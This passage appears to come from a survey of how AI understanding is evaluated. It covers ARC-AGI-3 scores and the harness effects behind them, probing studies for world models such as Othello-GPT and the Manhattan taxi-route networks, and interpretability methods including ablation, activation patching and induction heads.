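Because of the square, a system that solves many levels clumsily can have nearly as low a score as one that solves almost none. The score is still a total, and it does not show whether a failure came from poor exploration, a wrong idea of the rules or bad planning. To find the cause, a researcher has to look at the results for each level and the record of play.

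*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the previous year's competition, treats action efficiency as a measure of learning efficiency. This is not quite learning efficiency in Chollet's sense, because the action count includes experience in the new game but not in any similar games that a model played in training. The foundation tries to limit the advantage from such training by keeping 110 games private and making them unlike the public ones, but outsiders cannot check what companies have used for training.

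### The scores and the harness

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best official score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two best results for one model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a task. A harness turns the state of the game into input for the model, passes the model's action back to the game and controls what the model can still see of its earlier work. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the developer built for its own model. For Astra, these features preserve its hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condense long histories.

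The results for several levels of reasoning effort show how much this mattered:

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different levels of reasoning effort, so the fairest comparison is between 62.7% and 98.6%. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

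OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness of the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the history once the record grew too long. The model could see its recent moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

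In Chen and colleagues' terms, these are results for embedded systems, meaning a trained model together with the memory that the software gives it. Neither harness tests the parameters alone. The low scores of earlier models are therefore weaker evidence of an inability to learn than they first appeared, since part of the difficulty was that the models had to reconstruct their plans at every turn, while human players could remember their own thinking. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it treats all models alike and because it expects a truly general system to cope with those conditions. That is a reasonable way to test whether a system is truly general, but a model may fail because it lacks memory of its earlier reasoning.

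A harness can add more than memory. Before the release, a team at Duke University built one with a few of the public games in mind. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0% on another. Some of a score like this may be due to the harness's designers rather than the model, and only results on games the designers had not seen can show how much.

Comparisons across models also need to account for the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

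### What Astra's play reveals

On the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By the benchmark's measure, it learned these games more efficiently than people do. This contradicted ARC Prize's expectation that models would need far more exploration than people even when they solved the games. ARC Prize does not conclude that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

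The records of play also contain clues about strategy. Astra wrote notes in its own shorthand, listing the positions of objects, the effects of controls and the next steps of a plan. One note gave the turn, the player's coordinates, what the player was carrying and which way it faced. In a third harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote programs for individual games. It wrote a route finder for a maze with guards, then added rules for combat and the guards' movements. It used another program to compare its predictions with what happened.

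A person who learns a maze by walking around it probably does nothing like this, and the people in ARC Prize's tests could not run code. The programs show one way the combined system can solve a game. They are weaker evidence about how Astra plays without code, and the notes alone do not show that Astra used them to choose its moves.

### Tasks from animal research

*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced an earlier interactive benchmark, a simulated physical world in which artificial agents face tasks modelled on animal experiments. One of its aims was to separate abilities that occur together in animals but may not in machines. An animal that can work out where food has gone can usually walk around an obstacle to reach it, whereas a trained agent might manage only one. The organisers of the accompanying competition therefore plotted the leading entries' results along several axes.

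*The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) presents a later version as a "virtual laboratory" for AI researchers and for psychologists who study animals and children. Experimenters can use it to build the control conditions that such research relies on. For example, food could disappear behind one of two walls while the agent watches. An agent that always turns left would find the food whenever it was behind the left wall, so the experimenter would vary the side and then change the colour and size of the walls.

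Agents in a physical world also have to see and steer, so a failure in Animal-AI can have more causes than one in ARC-AGI-3, where seeing and steering are easy by design.

### One rule, five uses

ARC asks for only one use of a rule, which is to produce the output for a new input. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, test whether a model that has worked out the rule can also use it in other ways. For each puzzle, the model sees the usual examples and then, in separate sessions, has to:

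- write a program that carries out the rule;
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it;
- make a new pair of its own;
- repair a pair that breaks the rule;
- work backwards from an output to a possible input.

Programs written for each puzzle generate new examples and check most of the answers. Some of the faulty pairs come from mistakes people made on the same puzzles, and these were generally the hardest for the models to spot.

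Beger and colleagues gave the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 to five models from early 2026. The models produced 63% to 89% of the ordinary output grids, but passed all five new tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. The two measures also ranked the models differently. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest ordinary score, 63.4% compared with 72.9% for MiniMax M2.5, but it passed all five tests on 38.6% of the puzzles, compared with 20.6% for MiniMax M2.5. No model passed all five tests on more than 8% of the 50 new puzzles that the researchers made.

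Some of the drop occurs simply because more tests give a model more chances to fail. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all five only 59% of the time. To account for this, the researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything and compared five different tests with one test repeated five times. The different tests exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials and the repeated ones in 20.2%. Without the task of making a new pair, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. This is therefore modest evidence that different tests expose more failures than repeated ones.

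They also report that models contradict their own rules. When a model wrote a correct program for a puzzle but got another test on that puzzle wrong, its answer agreed with the program in only 21% of cases on the public puzzles. Most of these errors therefore did not come from applying the program's rule consistently. Low agreement is expected, because an answer that breaks the rule will nearly always disagree with a program that implements it correctly. Since every test took place in a new session, the model may have inferred a different rule each time. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 of the puzzles were the same.

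Human scores on all five tests would help, but the researchers checked only that at least one colleague could solve each new puzzle in the ordinary way. People might also find it easier to recognise a rule than to write it as a program. The researchers also mostly ran the models at low reasoning effort. Still, the tests differ in what the model must learn from the examples. A procedure that only turns inputs into outputs is enough for the standard test, but repairing a faulty pair or working backwards requires a rule the model can use in more than one direction.

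## Testing for an internal model of a domain

A system that can use one rule for several tasks may be using a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of a domain and guides the system's behaviour. Someone who has memorised a hundred routes across a city can make many trips, but someone who knows the map can also find a way round a closed road. In a board game, a world model would record which squares are occupied, change with every move and affect which moves the system treats as legal.

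Researchers look for world models in two main ways. They try to read the state of the domain from a network's activations, or they check whether the network's behaviour is consistent with a single model of the domain.

### Reading the state from activations

The usual tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to recognise a property from them. The simplest kind is linear. If x is the list of numbers at one layer, the probe computes

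p = softmax(Wx)

where W is a table of weights with one row for each possible answer. Each row produces a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are probabilities.

Suppose x is (2, −1) and the rows for "empty", "black" and "white" are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The scores are 2, −1 and −2, so the probability of "empty" is e² / (e² + e⁻¹ + e⁻²) = 0.94.

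Training and testing a probe takes five steps:

1. Run the network on many inputs and record the activations at one layer.
2. Label each input with the true state, which a simulator or the rules of the domain can supply.
3. Adjust W to make the correct labels more probable, without changing the network itself.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on new inputs.
5. Compare this with simple guesses and with a probe trained on an untrained network.

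Li, Nye and Andreas used linear probes on BART and T5, two early language models, after training them further on two kinds of text. One kind lists the contents of several beakers of coloured liquid and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The other is transcripts from a text adventure game with rooms, containers and keys.

The probe identified the final contents of 75.5% of the beakers from T5's activations. This was a modest improvement over guessing that nothing had changed, which would be right for 62.7%, and over a probe on an untrained network, which reached 64.9%. The difference was clearer in the share of texts for which the probe got every beaker right, which was 14.3% with T5 and 0.4% with the untrained network. In the adventure game, the probe recovered the complete state 53.8% of the time with T5 and 11.3% with the untrained network.

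The information about a beaker was mostly in the activations for the words that first described it. BART and T5 process the whole text at once, so a later instruction can affect the activations for earlier words. To test whether the models relied on this information, the researchers took two texts that began the same way but ended differently. The first text ended by emptying the first beaker, and the second ended by emptying the second beaker. They then copied the second beaker's activations from the second text into the first, so that both beakers should be empty. T5's next instruction fitted this state 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% when it was given the two original texts.

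The probes often failed to recover the situations completely, even though the situations were very simple. The experiment also does not show whether the models' mistakes came from errors in how they represented the beakers.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, which changes the trapped discs' colour. The current board therefore depends on the whole history of the game.

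Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network called Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves. Its training data did not include the board or the rules, and represented each of the 60 playable squares only as a token, with no information about which squares were neighbours. The researchers trained one version on championship games from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

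The most probable next move was illegal 5.17% of the time for the network trained on championship games, 0.01% for the one trained on random games, and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether memorised games explained the low error rates, the researchers trained another network on 20 million games, none of which began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02% on games it could not have seen.

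They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Besides linear probes, they used nonlinear ones with an extra layer of calculation. The lowest error rates at any layer were:

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, so the researchers concluded that the network's representation of the board was not linear.

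In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the problem lay in the labels. They relabelled the discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player making the current move. A linear probe then classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, compared with 75.0% when the labels were "black" and "white".

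The choice of labels affects what a linear probe can find. Suppose one number in the activations is +1 for the current player's disc and −1 for the opponent's. A black disc then gives +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, so a linear probe can use this number to recognise "mine", but no fixed weight on it will recognise "black" on every turn. The first probe used the categories that a spectator would use. The network's categories make just as much sense because the rules are the same for both players, so the network can use one set of calculations for both.

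Both groups also tested whether the network used this representation. Li, Hopkins and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The intervention also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, with an average of 0.06 errors, so the network could not simply have been recalling positions from its training.

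Nanda and colleagues achieved much the same result by adding the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations. They also found evidence that the network doesn't always work out its moves from the board. If it did, the correct board should appear in the same layer as the correct moves or an earlier one. From about the middle of the game, the moves often appeared first, and this became more common as the board filled up. Editing the internal board late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, so the network probably still uses the board but has other ways of finding legal moves too. When few empty squares are left, for instance, a simpler rule may often be enough.

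### When the probe does the work

A list of Othello moves contains all the information needed to reconstruct the board. If a network's activations merely preserved that list, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules and work out the board from the moves. The probe's high accuracy would then come from its own learning, and the network might have no representation of the board.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a way to check for this. One common use of probes is to identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always count as an adverb, for example. Grammar is no help in learning such labels, so the probe has to memorise them. They then calculated

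selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Their results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, show why accuracy alone can be misleading:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

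All three probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech. But the large nonlinear probe learned the random labels nearly as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo represents. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, at 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because individual words were easier to identify and memorise there.

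Low selectivity is harder to interpret than high selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so a list of words and their labels would solve the task perfectly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.48% on random labels and so seemed the least selective of those compared, although other evidence suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels can come only from the probe. If the activations make it easy to tell which word is present, part of that success is due to the network.

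A control task also has to test for the shortcut that a probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes on two open language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes predict whether copying a state from a model's written reasoning into another run will lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state occurs. One control gives all states from the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states from the same position, so that position no longer helps to tell successes from failures. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their scores were higher by an average of 0.28 for LLaMA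 and 0.26 for Qwen.

For Othello-GPT, the untrained network works like a control task. The nonlinear probe got a quarter of the squares wrong on that network, so it could not work out the board from just any activations that depended on the moves. Training might still have arranged the information so that the probe could easily finish the calculation. The later linear result makes this less likely, because a linear probe can do very little calculation of its own.

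### Information that goes unused

Even a selective probe shows only that the information is available. Training a network to predict well need not remove harmless information. For example, Othello-GPT's activations might reveal how many moves the players have made in the top row, even if no later layer uses that number. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) raises this problem about the probes for beakers and game rooms. The swapped activations and the edited Othello boards are therefore better evidence for a world model than the probe's accuracy, because both experiments changed what the network did. Changing activations in this way is called an intervention, and it has its own pitfalls.

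### Consistent continuations

Researchers can also test for a world model without looking inside the network. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, do this for domains with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A city map is one example, where the state is the traveller's current intersection and destination. They derive two requirements from this structure:

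- If two sequences lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both. They call this **compression**.
- If two sequences lead to different states, the network should allow some continuation after one that it rejects after the other. They call this **distinction**.

Suppose two drivers reach the same intersection, one by going north and then east, the other by going east and then north. If they have the same destination, they can take the same routes from there. A network that allows a route for only one of them treats the intersection as two different places.

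Tests for a world model need to check continuations long enough to distinguish different states, because a program can often make a legal next move without tracking the state. In a variation of the game Connect 4, players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions without any information about the board. Checking single moves also can't distinguish a board with 997 discs in the third column from one with 998. If the other columns have room, any next move is legal on both boards, but only the first board has room for three more discs in the third column.

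To measure compression, Vafa and colleagues took pairs of sequences that led to the same state and sampled up to 30 continuations from the network after one sequence. The network passed only if it also gave every step of each continuation a probability above 1% after the other sequence. For distinction, they measured recall and precision. Recall was the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the network treated as distinguishing, and precision was the share of continuations the network treated as distinguishing that really did distinguish the states.

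### Taxi routes in Manhattan

The researchers applied these tests to networks trained on directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. They took the start and end points from real taxi rides and generated the routes on a map with 4,580 intersections. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. The training data contained the start, the destination and a series of directions such as "north" or "east", but not the map.

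The networks seemed to have learned the city well. Given new pairs of start and end points, they produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one in 97% of cases. A linear probe could usually read the current intersection from their activations. The new tests gave a different picture:

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
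|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The figures for legal turns are rounded, and every network made some illegal turns. The network trained on random walks could tell different places apart, but for half the states it failed to recognise that different routes had led to the same state. If the test had looked only one turn ahead, this network's compression score would have been 100%.

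The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by this network's routes. Their program kept the real intersections and added a false street only when real streets could not explain a route. The map included streets that ran over other streets and streets with physically impossible directions, such as one labelled northwest that led east.

Occasional slips could also create false streets, even if the network had the right map. As a control, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so random slips do not explain the map drawn from the network's routes. That drawing is one attempt to fit contradictory routes onto a single map, not a picture of something inside the network.

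The network trained on shortest routes also coped badly with detours. At each turn, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's choice with another legal direction, always leaving some way to reach the destination. Without detours, it completed 99% of trips. This fell to 69% when the chance of a detour at each turn was 1%, and to 8% when the chance was 10%. The network trained on random walks still completed 74% of trips when the chance was 75%.

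The drop to 69% is worse than it looks. The training routes averaged just under 40 directions, and with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about two thirds of trips that long have no detour. The network may therefore have failed on nearly every trip that had one. But it had never seen a route that departed from the shortest path, so a detour also put it in an unfamiliar situation. It might have learned much of the map and still been unable to use it there, which would be a failure of performance rather than competence. The compression and distinction scores make this explanation less plausible, but the detour results alone can't rule it out.

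### Othello and seating puzzles

The same tests confirm part of the Othello result. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games scored 98% for compression, 99% for distinction precision and 100% for recall. The one trained on championship games scored 0%, 65% and 27%. Random legal play leads to a much wider range of positions than championship play. Strong players also avoid many legal moves, so a network trained on their games may give those moves a very low probability. Part of its poor score may therefore reflect the players' strategy rather than a failure to learn the rules.

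Vafa and colleagues also tested language models from 2023 and 2024, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that gave enough information to determine the whole arrangement, but scored only 21% for compression and 56% for distinction recall. The best compression score in their results was 53%, for Qwen 1.5 110B. (Their discussion says that no model exceeded 40%, which does not match this figure.)

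These scores are harder to interpret than those for taxi routes. The researchers could not access the probabilities of GPT-4's tokens, so they asked the models in words whether a new statement was compatible with the earlier ones. They tried five statements for each pair of descriptions and counted a failure if the model's verdicts for the two descriptions differed on any statement. A model that judged each statement correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, would give the same verdict for both descriptions 74.5% of the time on a single statement, but only 23% of the time on all five. GPT-4's low score could come from ordinary slips in reasoning, and the puzzles had no control with random errors like the one for taxi routes. Newer models may make fewer such slips.

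### Planetary orbits

Another way to test for a world model is to see what a network learns most easily from a few examples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) call this an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others when the data allow several. Unlike the probes described so far, this probe does not read activations.

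Consider a network that has learned to predict the moves of a counter along a line. The researchers give each position on the line a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network further on 100 labelled examples. If the network keeps track of positions, it should give the same label to new sequences that end in the same place. The researchers repeat this with many sets of random labels and measure

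- respecting state: how often two sequences that lead to the same state receive the same label;
- distinguishing state: how often two sequences that lead to different states receive different labels.

After rescaling, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative on both measures. A network needs to do well on both, because one that gave every sequence the same label would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

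To study planetary orbits, the researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. The network saw their positions at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error. Kepler's ellipses can also predict orbits, so the researchers asked whether the network had also learned anything like Newton's mechanics.

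They trained it on small sets of quantities that depended on the planets' relative positions, velocities and masses. It generalised poorly, often giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. They then trained it to predict the force on each planet, which according to Newton follows

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. With 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, the network's predictions for the rest were poor. A simple method that received the true state instead of the network's activations predicted them well.

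The researchers trained the network on forces in thousands of other systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find out what law its predictions followed. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), and none was close to Newton's. The changing results mainly show that no single simple law described the network's predictions. They don't show that the network had adopted these formulas as laws of physics, because a search for formulas always returns something.

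A planet is so light compared with its sun that its mass hardly affects its path, so the network could not infer that mass from positions alone. The training data therefore included two known forces from each test system, which gave the network indirect information about the masses. Another network was trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but the formula for its predictions, F ∝ m₁ / eʳ, was still wrong.

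*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) offers an explanation for why the network did not find Newton's law. It reports that changes to how networks represented positions, or to their training, could lead to a model like Kepler's, which fits ellipses to the orbit. A model like Newton's appeared only when the network could see no more than the last two positions. Over a short interval Δt, the next position is approximately

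2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

so a network that sees only two positions needs the acceleration, which depends on the force of gravity. With a longer history, it can fit an ellipse and never calculate a force. The evidence for both models comes from linear probes, so it does not show that the short-history network would pass the inductive bias test. But it makes the earlier failure less surprising, since in the original simulation planets did not affect each other and ellipses were all the network needed.

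### Passing one test and failing another

The taxi network trained on shortest routes passed the decoding test but failed the coherence tests. A probe could identify the current intersection from the network's activations 91% of the time, but the routes the network allowed from there still depended on the route taken to reach it. The network either did not use the location consistently or combined it with information about the earlier route that should no longer have mattered.

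Researchers can also miss an internal model by looking for the wrong representation. Linear probes for black and white alone would have found little sign of a board in Othello-GPT, although the version trained on random games almost always made legal moves. Behavioural tests have the advantage of working however the network represents states, because they depend only on whether two states are the same.

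Researchers disagree about what to conclude from such cases. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello games. They matched the models' internal features to the board without supervision, reporting up to 99% accuracy, and describe this as considerably stronger evidence that such models learn the board. Finding similar features in many models makes it less likely that the result is an accident of one network. But the objection from the taxi routes still applies, because researchers could also read the location well from all three of those networks.

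Vafa, Chang and colleagues are more sceptical. They conclude from their own Othello networks that such networks rely on partial or task-specific rules rather than a coherent model of the board. Training on the game did not improve the transformer on either of their measures. It scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for a network that learned the same labels from scratch. In the other four types of network, training on the game raised the first score but lowered the second. The networks tended to treat boards alike if they had the same legal next moves, even if the discs were arranged differently.

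This does not contradict the finding that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board to choose its moves. The inductive bias test measures which information a network relies on when it learns something new, and further training also changes the network. A network might track the full board during play but rely on the set of legal moves for a new task, because it was originally trained to predict those moves and they are easier for it to use. The distinction matters in practice because networks that did better on the inductive bias measures also tended to be better at learning new tasks about the board, such as judging which player had more discs. Success in editing the board representation is therefore evidence of how Othello-GPT plays, but only weak evidence that it could use the representation for anything else.

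The disagreement also depends on what researchers count as the domain. A network that fits ellipses has a usable model of orbits but not of gravity, so it could pass a test for Kepler's laws and fail one for Newton's. For either test, the researcher has to specify the states in advance. This is straightforward for a board game or a street map, where a program can supply the correct state after every move, but much harder for an ordinary conversation, where people may disagree about what the situation is and which details are part of it.

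## Finding the internal parts that produce a behaviour

A probe can find information that a network does not use, so researchers need interventions, like the edits to Othello-GPT's board, to learn what causes a behaviour. Interventions can also help them look for the circuit of components behind it. There are other ways to describe a mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, mentions work from the 1990s that described small networks as machines moving between a limited number of states. The advantage of a circuit is that it shows which components affect which others.

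### Ablation

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component from the calculation while the rest of the network runs as usual. If the behaviour gets worse, the component probably contributed to it. But damaging a network almost anywhere can make it worse at something, so the experiment needs a control. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) uses a common control, removing the same number of randomly chosen components and comparing the effects.

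Researchers also have to decide what to put in place of the component's output. Using zero can cause problems because the rest of the network may never normally receive a zero there. For example, a component that outputs numbers near 5 for every text carries no information about the text, but later layers have adapted to the 5 during training, so a 0 could disrupt their calculations. Mean ablation avoids this problem by using the component's average output over many inputs, which removes only the information that varies from one input to another.

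If ablating a component has no effect on a behaviour, the component may still have been producing it, with another component compensating once the first was removed. A large effect shows that the component matters, but not what it does.

### Activation patching

Activation patching can answer a more specific question, because it replaces activations with ones from a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual form, which overwrites some of a model's activations during one run with activations saved from another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experiment takes three runs:

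1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt about the Eiffel Tower and answers "Paris". The researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it reads the prompt about the Colosseum and answers "Rome".
3. In the patched run, it reads about the Colosseum again, but the researchers replace the activations at one layer and one token with those from the clean run.

If the model now answers "Paris", the replaced activations carried enough information to change the answer. Researchers repeat the patched run for many layers and tokens to locate this information.

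The effect is often partial, so they need a measure of it. A logit is the score a model gives to a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Let *m* be the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The share of the behaviour that the patch restores is then

share = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

Suppose *m* is 4 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 3 in the patched run. The patch then restores (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 80% of the difference in *m* between the clean and corrupted runs.

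The patched component is not necessarily responsible for 80% of the behaviour. The same information may pass through several layers in turn, and a patch at any of them could restore most of the answer, so the shares can add up to far more than 100%. The direction of the patch also affects the result. If either of two components can supply "Paris" by itself, patching just one of them into the corrupted run will restore the answer, but patching one corrupted component into the clean run will change nothing because the other still works.

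The choice of measure can also change the result. If we consider only the two cities, the logit differences in the example correspond to probabilities of 98%, 27% and 95% for "Paris". The same patch therefore restores 80% of the behaviour when measured by logit difference, but 96% when measured by probability. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that such choices can lead to different conclusions about a model. It recommends creating the corrupted prompt by replacing words with similar ones, as in the example, because some other methods seem to put the model in a state unlike any it normally enters. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes a ten-step checklist for reviewing such experiments. Its steps include repeating the analysis with other measures, corruptions and prompts, and looking for components that duplicate the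 effect or work against it.

### Induction heads

The attention in each layer consists of several attention heads, which work side by side and compute their own weights. The components that continue patterns, which came up earlier in connection with principled understanding, are attention heads of a particular kind. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, call them induction heads. They follow the rule

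[A] [B] … [A] → [B]

which means that if B came after A earlier in the text, B is likely to come after A again. For example, a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" may later reach the word "Aunt". Two heads in different layers work together to predict "Sally":

- A **previous-token head** copies information about each token into the vector of the token after it. The vector for "Sally" now records that "Aunt" came before it.
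- An **induction head** in a later layer compares the newest token, "Aunt", with these records. It finds the match at "Sally", attends to it and raises the logit for "Sally" as the next token.

The rule works for any A and B, so it is a general procedure rather than a list of familiar phrases. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by showing their models repeated sequences of random tokens, where phrases from the training data could not help. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that had come next the first time and made that token more likely.

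The researchers' larger hypothesis was that these heads account for most in-context learning, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. Some heads may follow a looser version of the rule, in which the new A only has to resemble the old one. They measured in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th.

They tracked this measure throughout the training of models of many sizes. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after the models had been trained on between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A difference of 0.4 means the probability of the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as high late in the text as early in it. Induction heads appeared in the same period. One-layer models developed no induction heads and little in-context learning, as one would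 expect if induction heads depend on a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together because of a common cause, such as a more general ability to combine layers. The researchers therefore changed some models so that a single layer could use information about a token and the one before it. One-layer models then developed in-context learning too, and deeper models developed it earlier. The researchers also removed induction heads from small trained models. In those with only attention layers, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from these heads.

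Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their full-scale models. Their evidence for those models was mainly that the same things happened at the same time, and even the timing was uncertain because they had as few as 15 snapshots of a large model's training. They described the case for large models as circumstantial.

### What later work revised

In-context learning can also mean learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as giving the opposite of a word. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested whether induction heads or function vector heads are responsible for this ability in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Function vector heads are attention heads whose activations encode which task the examples demonstrate.

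Yin and Steinhardt used activation patching to find the function vector heads. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that a prompt no longer showed the task, and then replaced one head's activations with their average from correct prompts. A head scored highly if this made the right answer more likely. The function vector heads hardly overlapped with the induction heads. In seven models, no head was in the top 2% for both.

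The researchers then removed heads using mean ablation. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy on the tasks somewhat, and removing function vector heads reduced it more. But heads that scored highly on one measure tended to score fairly highly on the other, so the researchers repeated the experiment without removing the top heads of the other group. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads did. Removing function vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

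Induction heads generally mattered more in models with over 345 million parameters on the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. The earlier finding is therefore better supported as a claim about predicting the next word of a long text than about learning new tasks. Many function vector heads behaved like induction heads early in training and changed later. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler mechanism may help a network learn the more complex one, though they call this speculation.

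Induction heads can still be essential when the task is closer to continuing a pattern. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

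### Testing a candidate algorithm

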